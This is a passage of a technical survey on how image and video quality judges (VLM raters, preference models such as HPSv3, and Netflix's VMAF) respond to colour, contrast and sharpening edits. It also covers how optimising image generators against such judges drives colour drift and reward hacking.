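Researchers still develop methods specifically for contrast. *No-reference Quality Assessment of Contrast-distorted Images using Contrast-enhanced Pseudo Reference* (2025) makes a contrast-enhanced version of the input to use in place of the missing original. The test images were 250 from TID2013, 655 from the contrast database CCID2014 and 116 from CSIQ. The CSIQ images include only contrast reductions, so high accuracy on them doesn't show whether a metric recognises excessive contrast.

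### Vision-language models under brightness and colour edits

General vision-language models also change their ratings after simple edits. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Fooling the LVLM Judges*, asked eight models to rate how well images from DALL-E 3 matched their instructions. There were 100 images each of people, animals, illustrations, indoor scenes and outdoor scenes. The models then rated copies that the researchers had brightened, adjusted with a gamma curve (which mainly shifts the midtones), or edited in other ways. Brightening a picture of three flamingos doesn't change how many there are, so the rating should stay the same.

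The score usually rose. Across the five models with detailed results, brightening raised the average in 22 of 25 combinations of model and subject, and the gamma edit raised it in 23. The percentage changes can look large because the starting scores were low. For example, GPT-4.1-mini's rating of animal pictures rose by 11%, from 1.02 to 1.13. The effect also depends on content: GPT-4o rated brightened indoor scenes 14% higher and brightened pictures of people 2% lower.

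Adding a black border, which doesn't brighten the picture itself, raised GPT-4.1-mini's average score by 10.4%, more than brightening (5.9%) or gamma adjustment (6.2%). Some of the apparent response to brightness may therefore be a response to editing in general. The experiment used only one strength of each edit, so it doesn't show whether a very bright, washed-out image would lose points.

Instructions did little to stop GPT-4.1-mini from rating brightened images higher. Hwang and colleagues found that brightening still raised its ratings by 6.2% when they told it to disregard superficial changes, and by 5.7% when they asked it to reason step by step. They also had the model choose between pairs of images and found that edits could reverse which set won. This doesn't show that a colour edit alone can change the winner, because they used the most effective edit for each subject, which for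 this model was never brightness or gamma.

*Seeing Is Not Perceiving* (Tsai and Lai, 2026) repeated published consumer experiments with GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.4-mini in place of the human participants. One of these experiments tested saturation, though for marketing rather than image quality, and found that people judged a product to be larger when its colour was more saturated. GPT-5.4-mini reproduced this effect at nearly the human size, with average size estimates of 14.95 for the more saturated product and 14.60 for the less saturated one (p = 0.010). GPT-4o-mini's estimates differed in the same direction, but the difference narrowly missed significance (p = 0.052).

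In another experiment, people had chosen less saturated pictures for events in the distant future. Neither model did, although both could tell the saturation levels apart when asked. Detecting a colour change and responding to it as people do are evidently separate abilities, so checking that a model can describe an image as oversaturated doesn't show whether its quality ratings treat oversaturation sensibly.

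### When the prompt asks for dull or ugly colours

How a score should change after a colour edit depends on what the user wanted. If a prompt asks for a gloomy, washed-out street, a preference model's score should rise as the image loses colour. Xu's neutral prompt can't test this, but an experiment by Guo and colleagues does.

A language model rewrote 300 ordinary image captions so that each requested two to four qualities that people usually consider bad, such as poor lighting, clashing colour or blur. Image generators then made one picture from each original caption and one from each rewritten prompt, and the judges scored both pictures against the rewritten prompt. A judge that followed the rewritten prompt should have preferred the picture made from it. A separate vision-language model, whose results agreed well with human ratings, identified which picture actually matched the prompt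 better.

| Judge | Share of correct choices |
|---|---|
| BLIP-L (no preference training) | 0.965 |
| CLIP-L (no preference training) | 0.913 |
| PickScore | 0.851 |
| ImageReward | 0.762 |
| HPSv2.1 | 0.565 |
| HPSv3 | 0.381 |

HPSv3 did worse than chance. In one example, the prompt specified a noisy, badly lit picture, and HPSv3 gave 11.56 to the polished image and 0.17 to the one that matched the prompt. CLIP and BLIP, the kinds of model several of these judges were built from, mostly chose the correct image. This suggests that the prompts weren't too hard to interpret, and that training on human preferences led the judges to override them. HPSv2.1 also appears sensitive to how an image looks, because something about the unattractive images outweighed the prompt in more than 40% of cases.

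The researchers found the same problem with real photographs. They selected 2,928 deliberately unconventional photographs from AVA and wrote a prompt describing each one and its style. They then generated a clean image for each from a prompt that left out the style. HPSv3 scored the clean images an average of 5.90 points higher than the photographs, on a scale of roughly 0 to 15, even though the prompt used for scoring asked for the unconventional style. The gap was about 8 points for extreme exposure and 13.2 for the look of degraded film.

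These tests changed several things at once, so they don't show how much of the penalty came from colour. A picture with clashing colours might also have been blurred or badly composed. The results still mean that a dose-response curve measured with a neutral prompt may not carry over to a prompt that requests a particular look. A cleaner experiment would remove the colour from one photograph in steps and score every copy against two prompts that differ only in whether they ask for black and white.

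The limited evidence on black-and-white photographs comes from aesthetic predictors, which do not take the prompt as input. Baidu's *ERNIE-Image Technical Report* (2026) compared four predictors on 1,000 images ranked by people trained in art, design and photography. The LAION predictor's rank correlation with those rankings was 0.29. Two newer predictors, ArtiMuse and UniPercept, reached 0.43 and 0.45, and Baidu's own model reached 0.74. Baidu's model had an advantage because it was trained on data from the same kind of annotation.

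Baidu concluded from a selection of example images that ArtiMuse and UniPercept overrate black-and-white photographs. This is the reverse of a bias towards vivid colour, and it differs from the experiment by Lin and colleagues, in which people rated pleasant photographs lower without their colour. But Baidu compared different photographs rather than versions of the same one. Photographers who choose to work in black and white may also take more care over light and composition, and the predictors could be responding to that. Removing the colour from ordinary snapshots and scoring them again would distinguish the two explanations.

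## Can contrast and colour edits raise a score that compares a video with its original?

VMAF, Netflix's video metric, is full-reference, meaning it compares a video with its original, but editing the video often doesn't lower its score. Sharpening the video or stretching its contrast can raise its VMAF, sometimes above the score of the untouched original. PSNR, another full-reference metric, does fall as edits move the picture away from the original. Full-reference metrics are therefore not necessarily safe from the colour biases of judges that see a single image.

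### How VMAF computes a score

The version of VMAF used for most published results computes six numbers for each frame. Four measure visual information fidelity (VIF), an estimate of how much of the original's information survives, at scales from fine to coarse. The fifth is the detail loss metric (DLM), which estimates how much visible detail is left. The sixth measures motion as the difference between neighbouring frames. A function fitted to viewers' ratings by support vector regression then combines the six into one score, which the software limits to between 0 and 100.

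This list does not include colour. *Netflix VMAF (Video Multimethod Assessment Fusion)*, a page on Moscow State University's measurement software, gives luma, the brightness part of a video signal, as the only channel for computing VMAF. A video could therefore lose all its colour without any change in score, provided its luma stayed the same. A saturation slider can still affect the score, because raising HSV saturation lowers a pixel's weaker colour channels and therefore its luma.

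### Why extra contrast counts as detail

Li (2020), in *On VMAF’s property in the presence of image enhancement operations*, a memo from Netflix, traces the effect to VIF and DLM. VIF treats each small patch of the edited frame as the original patch multiplied by a gain $g$, plus noise with variance $\sigma_V^2$. The software estimates both from the variances of the original ($\sigma_C^2$) and the edited frame ($\sigma_D^2$) and from their covariance $\sigma_{CD}$:

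$$g = \frac{\sigma_{CD}}{\sigma_C^2}, \qquad \sigma_V^2 = \sigma_D^2 - g\,\sigma_{CD}$$

Compression tends to remove fine detail, so $g$ is usually below 1. But if someone multiplies every pixel by 1.5, then $g = 1.5$ and $\sigma_V^2 = 0$. In this model the patch now carries a stronger signal and no added noise. At each scale, VIF is

$$\mathrm{VIF} = \frac{\sum_i \log_2\left(1 + \dfrac{g_i^2 s_i^2\sigma_u^2}{\sigma_{V_i}^2 + \sigma_N^2}\right)}{\sum_i \log_2\left(1 + \dfrac{s_i^2\sigma_u^2}{\sigma_N^2}\right)}$$

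where $s_i^2\sigma_u^2$ is the signal strength of patch $i$ in the original and $\sigma_N^2$ is a fixed amount of noise that stands for the limits of human vision. An identical copy gets exactly 1. For a patch whose signal is ten times the visual noise, a 20% contrast stretch gives $\log_2 15.4 / \log_2 11 = 1.14$, and a 50% stretch gives 1.32.

Increasing contrast can also raise DLM, but through a different mechanism. DLM splits both frames into wavelet coefficients, which record the strength of vertical, horizontal and diagonal detail at each location and scale. It then divides the edited frame into restored detail and added impairment. Restored detail normally can't exceed the original, so extra strength would count as impairment, but DLM makes an exception for contrast. If the ratio between vertical and horizontal detail is almost the same as in the original (within one degree, when expressed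 as an angle), all of the edited detail counts as restored. Suppose the original coefficients are 4 and 3, and a contrast stretch turns them into 6 and 4.5. The ratio hasn't changed, so DLM counts 6 and 4.5 as restored detail, and its value can rise above 1.

Li notes that sharpening and histogram equalisation act like local contrast stretches, so they can also raise VIF above 1. Netflix designed VMAF for ordinary compression and scaling, which don't push VIF above 1. VMAF's regression therefore probably had few training examples in the range that enhanced videos reach, so its scores there are largely extrapolation.

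### The 2019 study

A developer who knew about this effect could exploit it in a comparison of codecs, the software that compresses and decompresses video. Zvezdakova, Zvezdakov and colleagues (2019), in *Hacking VMAF with Video Color and Contrast Distortion*, tested two common edits on four Full HD videos. Unsharp masking subtracts a blurred copy from the picture and adds a multiple of the difference back. Histogram equalisation spreads the brightness values more evenly over the available range. For each video, a genetic algorithm searched for settings that raised VMAF while keeping SSIM, the structural similarity metric, as high as possible. The researchers then compressed the edited videos at 3 megabits per second and compared their scores with the unedited versions' scores.

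On *Bay time-lapse*, a scene of water and grass filmed in flat colours, histogram equalisation raised VMAF from 68 to 74, while SSIM fell from 0.88 to 0.86. On *Red kayak* and *Speed bag*, unsharp masking raised VMAF considerably and lowered SSIM slightly. On *Crowd run*, unsharp masking didn't raise VMAF, and equalisation raised it only a little. The sharpening was gentle, with multiples between 0.045 and 0.179, and the researchers judged the frames before and after to be nearly identical.

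The researchers concluded that VMAF was unsuitable for some codec comparisons. Their scores show that a developer could gain VMAF points without improving compression. The study had no viewers, so it doesn't show whether the edit also made the video look better. It may have, since flat footage usually gets more contrast in post-production.

The steady SSIM values don't settle this. Apart from small constants, multiplying contrast by $k$ changes SSIM's contrast term to

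$$\frac{2k}{1 + k^2}$$

which is 0.98 for a 20% stretch. In one of Li's examples, a contrast-stretched frame still had an SSIM of 0.987 although its PSNR was only 24.4 decibels. SSIM can stay high whether viewers like a contrast edit or not. And despite the study's title, both edits work mainly on brightness, so the results are about contrast much more than colour.

### How VMAF NEG limits the gain

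In July 2020, Netflix added a variant called VMAF NEG, for "no enhancement gain", which changes only the VIF and DLM features. In VIF, the software replaces each gain with $\min(g_i, 1)$. In DLM, it stops restored detail from exceeding the original, so the coefficients 6 and 4.5 in the example above go back to 4 and 3. Both limits are adjustable. A limit of 1.2 would allow credit for a gain of up to 20%, though Li's experiments only cover a limit of 1.

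Li compared the two versions on the first frame of *Akiyo*, a small test clip, with the clipping at 100 turned off:

| Frame | Default VMAF | VMAF NEG | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 97.4 | 97.4 | 0.0 |
| Sharpened | 112.0 | 85.3 | 26.7 |
| Histogram equalised | 144.0 | 78.7 | 65.3 |
| Compressed with libaom | 95.1 | 93.4 | 1.7 |
| Compressed with libaom, tuned for VMAF | 104.8 | 87.7 | 17.1 |

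Google gave libaom, an encoder for the AV1 video format, an option that processes frames before compression to raise VMAF. On this frame, the option raises the default VMAF score by almost 10 points but lowers the NEG score by almost 6. Clipping, which is on by default, would show the tuned frame's score as 100 and hide the fact that it had gone above 100.

NEG penalises both enhancements, scoring the sharpened frame 12 points below the original and the equalised frame almost 19 below. DLM treats contrast beyond the limit on restored detail as added impairment, which can mask detail. This probably explains part of the drop. For both versions, the change in the sharpened frame's score would differ in size or direction from the judgement of a viewer who prefers that frame.

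Li checked NEG against viewers' ratings on two datasets and found its accuracy essentially unchanged, although scores typically fell by 1 to 3 points. Those datasets contain compression and scaling damage but no deliberate enhancement. The results therefore show that NEG is safe to use on ordinary compressed video, but not whether 85 is a fair score for a sharpened frame.

### The 2021 study

Siniukov, Antsiferova and colleagues, also at Moscow State University, ran a much larger search in *Hacking VMAF and VMAF NEG* (2021) and asked viewers about some of the results. Their 618 videos included professional footage, user-made clips and computer graphics. They tried gamma correction, linear contrast, unsharp masking, and several kinds of histogram equalisation and tone mapping, which compresses a wide range of brightness into a narrower one.

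The largest gains came from CLAHE, a form of histogram equalisation that works on small regions and limits how much it stretches the contrast in each one. Its median gain in VMAF was 50.2%, a quarter of videos gained more than 86.8%, and the largest gain was 218.8%. These gains are visible only when scores are not clipped at 100, because an unedited original already scores close to that. Compressed videos start lower, so a gain can show even with clipping on. When the researchers added compression at 2 to 10 megabits per second, the gains were similar, and generally larger at high bitrates.

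In the viewer test, 114 people compared six versions of six videos in pairs, giving 1,584 answers. The original won 58.3% of its comparisons with edited versions, which the researchers took to mean that the two were mostly hard to tell apart. But that figure pools five edits that people liked to different degrees. They preferred Drago's method, a kind of tone mapping, to all the other versions, including the original, and liked gamma correction combined with unsharp masking least.

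VMAF's gains don't follow this order. CLAHE raised the score by an average of 68 points on the six videos, nearly twice as much as Drago's method, which people preferred. The least popular edit gained about 35 points, almost as much as the most popular one. One ocean video, whose score CLAHE raised by 191 points, inflates all these averages. At least one enhancement deserved some increase in score, but the default score didn't distinguish it from an edit that made videos look worse.

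NEG reduced the problem but didn't remove it. Across 22 compressed videos, gamma correction with unsharp masking raised NEG scores by 5.93% on average, and by more than 5% for 15 of the videos. The largest gain was 23.6%. Viewers had ranked this combination last, although the settings may have differed, since the researchers didn't run a separate viewer test on the videos they tuned for NEG.

NEG's limit only applies once a feature exceeds the original's level, and compression normally leaves it below that. If an encoder reduces local contrast to 0.8 of the original, boosting contrast by 25% beforehand can bring $g$ back to about 1 without reaching the limit. This is a likely reason preprocessing still raises NEG scores. Whether it counts as cheating is debatable, because the result may be closer to the original in contrast even if noise and halos make it look worse.

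### Tests from 2025 and 2026

More recent experiments optimise the score directly, using software that computes how each pixel affects VMAF. Kuznetsov, Aistov and Koroteev (2025), in *Towards properties of adversarial image perturbations*, searched for the small pixel changes that raise default VMAF the most. Changing pixels by at most one level out of 255 raised the score by as much as 10 points. In another frame, a typical change of about 2.5 levels raised it to 134.1. Although the search was not set up to increase contrast, the changes it found mostly did so, making bright pixels brighter and dark pixels darker, especially near edges.

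The gains were much larger than those from CLAHE or unsharp masking at the same PSNR. Bigger changes produced visible artefacts, but the score stayed very high. The researchers also started from random noise and adjusted it until VMAF reached 100. The result was a poor copy of the original, so even a perfect score doesn't guarantee that a picture matches its reference.

NEG has similar weaknesses as a training target. In *On Optimizing Image Codecs for VMAF NEG*, Fingscheidt, Karabutov and colleagues (2026) further trained either the encoder or the decoder of three neural image codecs, using NEG as the only measure of picture quality. Retraining the encoder raised NEG by 2 to 4 points and lowered PSNR by 1.7 to 3.3 decibels. Retraining the decoder did much more damage. In one codec, NEG rose from 79.8 to 85.1 while PSNR fell from 31.6 to 13.9 decibels, a typical pixel error of about 52 levels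 instead of 7. The decoded pictures had horizontal lines, ringing around edges or checkerboard patterns.

Adding two other full-reference measures to the training loss removed the worst of these failures. The researchers judged the pictures themselves, but the artefacts were so obvious that a panel of viewers would very probably have agreed. NEG may still be a good metric for codecs that were not trained on it. Fingscheidt and colleagues cite a study in which NEG correlated best with human judgements of images from JPEG AI, a neural compression standard.

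Sharpening doesn't always raise default VMAF, either. *Region-Adaptive Video Sharpening via Rate-Perception Optimization* (Pang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) applied unsharp masking uniformly to 100 videos before compressing them. The sharpened versions needed between 17% and 246% more data to reach the same VMAF as unsharpened video, depending on the encoder, dataset and amount of sharpening. The paper used multiples of 1.5 and 3.0, at least eight times as strong as the settings in the 2019 study, and sharpened noise takes many bits to encode. Gentle sharpening can thus raise VMAF with little extra data, while strong sharpening increases the data needed to reach a given score.

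### Fidelity or enhancement

The disagreement over VMAF is partly about what a quality score is for. Someone streaming an old, soft-looking video may want to sharpen it, and viewers may prefer the result. PSNR would penalise that improvement, and so would NEG in Li's examples. The success of Drago's tone mapping in the 2021 viewer test supports this objection to penalising enhancement, as do the older experiments in which people preferred photographs with slightly more contrast or chroma than the original.

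But whether an enhancement improves a video depends on how strong it is and where it is applied. Pang and colleagues observed that sharpening improved areas of moderate texture, amplified noise in flat backgrounds and put halos around dense feathers. *Frequency-Assisted Adaptive Sharpening Scheme Considering Bitrate and Quality Tradeoff* (2025) describes some videos whose quality rose with more sharpening, some whose quality fell, and some whose quality peaked and then declined. A metric that gives credit for enhancement has to identify where that peak lies. Li acknowledges that default VMAF tends to overrate videos that have been enhanced too much.

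A codec comparison is meant to show which codec preserves a given video best at a given file size, and anyone can sharpen a video before encoding it with any codec. Siniukov and colleagues cite work on libaom in which preprocessing saved 37.91% of the data at equal VMAF, while better compression decisions alone saved 4.69%. Credit for sharpening would therefore obscure the differences in compression. Outsiders can't remove the preprocessing step from a proprietary encoder, so the metric has to exclude its effect.

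Fidelity arguably matters outside codec tests too. A film's director and colourist chose its contrast deliberately, and a streaming service that increases it changes their work, even if most viewers approve. This argument is much weaker for a phone video that nobody colour-graded.

### Which version to use now

Netflix recommends different versions of VMAF for different purposes. Li's memo recommends NEG for evaluating codecs, and Siniukov and colleagues report that Netflix recommends default VMAF for measuring compression and enhancement together. Netflix's *VMAF* repository page still describes NEG as suited to codec evaluation. Researchers can also report both scores, as *A Tri-Dynamic Preprocessing Framework for UGC Video Compression* (2025) does for a method that prepares user-made videos for compression. In some categories, a simpler baseline raised default VMAF more than the method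 did, which the paper attributes partly to a "slight hack" of the metric.

In June 2026, Netflix released a new generation of models, VMAF v1, and kept the older ones available as v0. According to Fora Soft, a video software company, v1 limits enhancement gain by default and needs no separate NEG model. A team that wants credit for deliberate enhancement can still use the default v0 model, but needs a viewer test to find out whether the enhancement helped.

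Fora Soft's *VMAF explained* warns that scores from the two generations aren't interchangeable. Netflix also removed VIF from v1 and added measurements of colour and of banding, the visible steps that compression can leave in smooth gradients. The 2019 and 2021 gains therefore don't carry over directly to v1, and a saturation edit that v0 couldn't detect may now change the score.

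## What happens to colour when images are optimised for one judge?

Optimising images for one judge's score can change the look of a whole collection, even if the score rises only slightly with saturation. Each round of selection or training favours high-scoring images, which are slightly more saturated than the rest. Simple arithmetic predicts how far the colours should shift, and experiments show where real optimisers shift them further.

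### How selection turns a weak correlation into drift

Best-of-n selection is the easiest case to calculate. Suppose a generator makes $n$ images for a prompt, and among such images the judge's score and the saturation are jointly normal with correlation $\rho$. An image whose score is $z$ standard deviations above average will then have a saturation $\rho\,\sigma_v z$ above average, where $\sigma_v$ is the standard deviation of saturation. For the winning image, the expected $z$ is $e_n$, the expected maximum of $n$ draws from a standard normal distribution. Selection therefore moves mean saturation by

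$$\Delta \bar v = \rho\,\sigma_v\,e_n$$

With a correlation of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 10 points on a scale from 0 to 100, the shift is 2.1 points for $n = 4$ ($e_4 = 1.03$) and 3.5 points for $n = 16$ ($e_{16} = 1.77$). The shift grows more slowly as $n$ increases, reaching 4.5 points for $n = 50$ and 6.5 points for $n = 1{,}000$.

A correlation of 0.2 means saturation accounts for only 4% of the variance in scores, and few people would notice an extra 3.5 points in a single picture. The effect is easier to see across a collection: after best-of-16 selection, about 17% of the images are as saturated as the top 10% were before. The drift also accumulates if a developer retrains the generator on the selected images and selects again. Five rounds would add about 18 points if the correlation and the spread stayed the same.

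The same assumptions give a result for training. Many methods maximise the average score minus a penalty for moving away from the original generator. The penalty is a weight $\lambda$ times the KL divergence, which measures how far the distribution of images has moved. Jena, Taghibakhshi and colleagues (2024), in *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, study this objective, which amounts to maximising

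$$\mathbb{E}_{p}[r] - \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, p_0)$$

where $r$ is the score, $p_0$ is the original distribution of images for a prompt and $p$ is the new one. The best possible $p$ multiplies each image's original probability by $e^{r/\lambda}$ and rescales the total to 1. For jointly normal score and saturation, this moves mean saturation by

$$\Delta \bar v = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(r, v)}{\lambda} = \frac{\rho\,\sigma_r\,\sigma_v}{\lambda}$$

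where $\sigma_r$ is the standard deviation of the score. For other distributions, the formula is a good approximation when the penalty is strong. With the numbers above, a penalty weight equal to $\sigma_r$ gives a shift of 2 points, and a weight one tenth as large gives 20. Best-of-16 selection corresponds to a weight of about $0.57\,\sigma_r$.

With either method, mean saturation rises by 2 points for every standard deviation gained in score. A stronger penalty or a smaller $n$ reduces this rise only by reducing the gain in score.

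Jena and colleagues prove that when $\lambda = 0$, and nothing constrains the generator, the best distribution consists of a single image per prompt, the one with the highest score. They conclude that reward hacking comes from maximising the expected score rather than from flaws in the judge. Their explanation is convincing for the loss of variety, but less so for colour. If a judge's score peaked at the saturation people like most, the single image would have that saturation. But they describe the textures of hacked images as overly saturated, which suggests that at least some judges' scores do not peak there.

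The right penalty also varies between generators. When Jena and colleagues trained on PickScore, SDXL made good images at $\lambda = 10$, while the smaller Stable Diffusion 1.4 broke down at that value and did best at 0.1. The formula assumes that training reaches the optimum, but a real run may not.

### What the arithmetic leaves out

The correlation in these formulas is calculated across different images for the same prompt, so it needn't come from the judge's response to colour. If a judge gives higher scores to garden pictures with more flowers, and those pictures are more saturated, selection will raise saturation even if recolouring a picture has no effect on its score. Colour drift is therefore weak evidence that the judge's scores depend spuriously on colour, unless a within-image test also shows this dependence.

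The formulas also assume a linear relation between score and saturation. Strong optimisation moves images outside the range where a line may fit, and a correlation measured on ordinary images can't show whether the judge's score then keeps rising, levels off or falls.

### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the generator makes several images for each prompt, the judge scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. A popular version, GRPO, first converts each score $r_i$ into an advantage by comparing it with the other scores in its group:

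$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r)}{\mathrm{std}(r)}$$

Because the scores in a group are divided by their standard deviation, the best image gets the same advantage whether the scores differ by a few thousandths or by a thousand times as much. HPSv2's small score differences therefore do not protect against colour drift here.

*Pref-GRPO* (2025) uses this to explain a failure with two judges, HPSv2 and UnifiedReward. In one run, the reward kept rising while image quality began to collapse at around step 160, with severe oversaturation. Reward hacking began earlier with HPSv2, whose scores within a group were closer together. The paper proposes rewarding an image for winning comparisons with the others in its group instead of for its raw score.

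Colour may also matter more as training proceeds. Suppose saturation accounts for 4% of the variance in scores within a group, which gives the correlation of 0.2 used above, and quality accounts for the rest. As training makes the images more uniformly good, the variance due to quality falls. If it falls to the level of the variance due to saturation, the correlation rises to 0.71. Each step then moves saturation about three and a half times as far, unless the spread of saturation has shrunk too.

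Reward hacking sometimes changes an image's style or content rather than its colour. *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that generators trained on preference models often settle into recurring styles, colours or visual templates, and that a KL penalty slows reward growth. In *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards* (2026), the training reward and the score from a held-out judge, PickScore, rose together at first, but PickScore later levelled off or fell. The images drifted towards an anime style and towards including people not mentioned in the prompt.

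### Preference training on judge-selected pairs

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the generator on pairs of images, one preferred and one rejected. It makes the preferred image more likely and the rejected one less likely, relative to a frozen copy of the original generator. People can label the pairs, but it is cheaper to generate several candidates and pair the ones a judge ranks best and worst.

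Pairing the best image with the worst doubles the colour gap. With 16 candidates and the same correlation of 0.2, the best image is on average 3.5 points more saturated than the mean and the worst is 3.5 points less. The preferred image is therefore about 7 points more saturated than the rejected one on average, and is the more saturated of the two in about 69% of pairs. A generator can learn a good deal about colour from thousands of such pairs. Using more candidates widens the gap further.

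In the basic form of this method, the judge scores only images from the original generator. Unlike in reinforcement learning, training therefore can't keep exploiting the judge's errors on the stranger images the generator produces as it changes. The generator can still add too much colour, because the pairs don't indicate how much extra colour is enough.

### Gradients through the judge

Software can compute how each pixel affects the score of most learned judges, as it can for VMAF. It can then pass this information back through the generator to adjust its weights directly. ReFL and DRaFT are two methods that do this.

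Zhang, Tzeng and colleagues (2024), in *Large-scale Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models*, suggested that methods with direct access to the judge's gradients are more prone to reward hacking. This is plausible because reinforcement learning can only reinforce what the generator has already produced by chance, while a gradient points towards changes that raise the score even if no sampled image contains them.

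Their evidence comes from training Stable Diffusion 2 on ImageReward with 1.5 million prompts. ReFL reached the highest ImageReward score, 1.29 on one set of test prompts, compared with 0.85 for their own reinforcement learning method and 0.82 for DRaFT. But when people compared images for 400 prompts, with five raters each, they ranked the reinforcement learning images first, DRaFT third and ReFL fourth out of five.

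This supports the idea that a high score can come from hacking, but it doesn't isolate the gradients as the cause. The reinforcement learning method also kept training on ordinary images to stop the generator from drifting, which may explain much of its advantage. RAFT, which uses no gradients from the judge, diverged in this experiment and came last. It repeatedly retrains a generator on its own highest-scoring images, much like the five rounds of selection above. The hacked images that Zhang and colleagues show contain too much detail and fine noise, so they aren't direct evidence about colour either.

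*Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026) repeats their hypothesis when describing earlier work, but also reports that reinforcement learning produced artefact-heavy images across many rewards.

### The brightness test

*MIRA* (Zhai, Singh and colleagues, 2025) compared all these methods using an obviously flawed reward that scored images only on how bright they were or, in a separate test, how dark. The score didn't reflect any judge's preferences, so the test shows how strongly each method shifts brightness when the score doesn't peak at a sensible level.

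The strongest of the existing methods was direct noise optimisation (DNO). A diffusion model makes an image by starting from random noise and removing it in steps. DNO leaves the model unchanged and uses the reward's gradient to adjust the noise for each image. When the prompt asked for a black animal and the reward was brightness, 50 rounds of DNO gave an unrealistic, overly white picture. When the reward was darkness, DNO made almost completely black images and lost a white cat that the prompt had requested.

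The table gives average image brightness over 45 animal prompts. The last column is the share of prompts on which GPT-4o chose the optimised image over one from the unmodified generator, Stable Diffusion 1.5.

| Method | Route | Brightness | Chosen over original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original generator | None | −0.123 | – |
| Best of 50 | Selection | 0.105 | 75.6% |
| Diffusion-DPO | Preference training | 0.485 | 77.8% |
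| DDPO | Reinforcement learning | 0.570 | 80.0% |
| D3PO | Preference training | 0.715 | 71.2% |
| DNO | Gradients | 0.945 | 75.6% |
| MIRA | Gradients with an image penalty | 0.805 | 91.1% |

Selection changed brightness least, as expected from its limited gain. The best of 50 normal draws lies on average 2.25 standard deviations above the mean, so the gain of 0.228 implies a standard deviation of about 0.10 among images for the same prompt. DNO's gain of 1.07 is more than ten times that standard deviation, which no practical number of samples would reach.

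Gradient-based optimisation doesn't always score higher than selection, however. In the same experiments, DNO raised the LAION predictor's score to 9.04, compared with 6.11 for best-of-50 selection. With HPSv2 as the reward, DNO reached only 0.287, compared with 0.321 for best-of-50 selection.

DNO already includes a rule that keeps the adjusted noise statistically similar to ordinary random noise. Zhai and colleagues argue that this isn't enough, because a small change in the noise can produce a very different image. Their remedy, MIRA, instead penalises changes in the distribution of images. Ideally the penalty would be the KL divergence between the images from the adjusted noise $z$ and those from the original noise $z_0$. That is too hard to compute, so MIRA minimises an approximation, averaged over sampling runs:

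$$\mathcal{L} = -r(x_0) + \beta \sum_t \sigma_t^2\left(\|s(x_t \mid z_0)\|^2 - \|s(x_t \mid z)\|^2\right)$$

Here $x_0$ is the finished image, $x_t$ is the partly denoised image at step $t$, and $\sigma_t^2$ is the amount of noise at that step. The vector $s$ is the model's estimate of how to change $x_t$ to make it more probable. Raising the penalty weight $\beta$ lowers the reward but keeps the image closer to the prompt.

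With this penalty, brightness still reached 0.805 and the animals stayed recognisable. GPT-4o chose MIRA's brightness-optimised images over DNO's on 78% of the animal prompts. This result is less impressive than it looks, because the researchers told GPT-4o to choose the image that best met the reward without sacrificing the prompt. They also told it to avoid the failures MIRA was meant to prevent, namely overly vibrant or saturated images and completely white or black ones.

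A study with 100 volunteers provided independent evidence, though only for learned judges. The volunteers preferred MIRA to DNO in 80.3% of comparisons when the reward was the LAION predictor, but in only 55.8% when the reward was HPSv2 and the generator was the larger SDXL.

MIRA's approximation of KL divergence can be negative, unlike a true KL divergence, so a value near zero doesn't guarantee that the images stayed close to the originals. Images did drift much less with MIRA than with DNO on a separate measure, CMMD (0.063 against 0.281). But the penalty limits how far an image moves without correcting the direction, so if a judge overrates saturation, a weaker version of the same colour shift can remain.

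### The inpainting study

*Follow-Your-Preference*, a study of inpainting (filling in missing parts of images), is the most informative experiment on how the choice of judge affects colour. The researchers tested nine judges: the LAION predictor, ImageReward, PickScore, HPSv2, HPSv3, UnifiedReward, CLIPScore, VQAScore and Perception Encoder. The last three mainly measure how well an image matches its text.

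The researchers used two generators with different designs, BrushNet and FLUX.1 Fill. For each prompt and masked picture, a generator made 16 candidates from different random seeds. A judge picked the best and the worst, and they trained the generator on these pairs with DPO. They repeated this for every judge with the same default settings, then scored the results on two benchmarks, BrushBench and EditBench, using all nine judges and GPT-4.

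As a control, the researchers also trained on randomly chosen pairs, which shows how much training alone changes the scores. The main results on BrushBench are below. For "Ensemble", they ranked the candidates with every judge and picked the pair by average rank.

| Generator | Pairs chosen by | HPSv2 score | PickScore score | GPT-4 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrushNet | No training | 27.509 | 22.133 | 79.4 |
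| BrushNet | Random choice | 27.501 | 22.130 | 79.2 |
| BrushNet | PickScore | 27.322 | 22.254 | 82.7 |
| BrushNet | HPSv2 | 27.818 | 22.137 | 79.9 |
| BrushNet | Ensemble | 27.797 | 22.229 | 82.2 |
| FLUX.1 Fill | No training | 27.476 | 22.327 | 83.9 |
| FLUX.1 Fill | Random choice | 27.475 | 22.328 | 83.5 |
| FLUX.1 Fill | PickScore | 27.530 | 22.341 | 84.2 |
| FLUX.1 Fill | HPSv2 | 27.605 | 22.356 | 84.7 |
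| FLUX.1 Fill | Ensemble | 27.560 | 22.346 | 84.6 |

On BrushNet, the two judges conflicted. Training on PickScore lowered the HPSv2 score by 0.187, far more than the 0.008 change from random pairs, while training on HPSv2 left the PickScore score almost unchanged. On FLUX.1 Fill, training on either judge raised both scores, and HPSv2 pairs raised the PickScore score slightly more than PickScore's own pairs did. EditBench showed the same conflict on BrushNet and the same agreement on FLUX.1 Fill.

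The researchers explain this by what they saw in example images, where training with HPSv2 tended to make pictures bright and vivid, and training with PickScore tended to make them dim and muted. BrushNet's pictures are already vibrant, so HPSv2 made their colours unnatural, while PickScore toned them down. FLUX.1 Fill's pictures are plainer and benefited from being made brighter and more vivid with HPSv2. GPT-4's scores are consistent with this explanation, as PickScore was the better training judge for BrushNet and HPSv2 was the better one for FLUX.1 Fill.

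An inverted U in people's preferences would produce this pattern. Stronger colour improves pictures below the peak and harms those above it. A developer therefore can't tell whether a judge is good or bad for training without knowing how colourful the generator's images already are.

But the 2025 study didn't measure colour. *Follow-Your-Preference++*, the extended 2026 version, reports that quantitative results support the two tendencies and place the ensemble between them.

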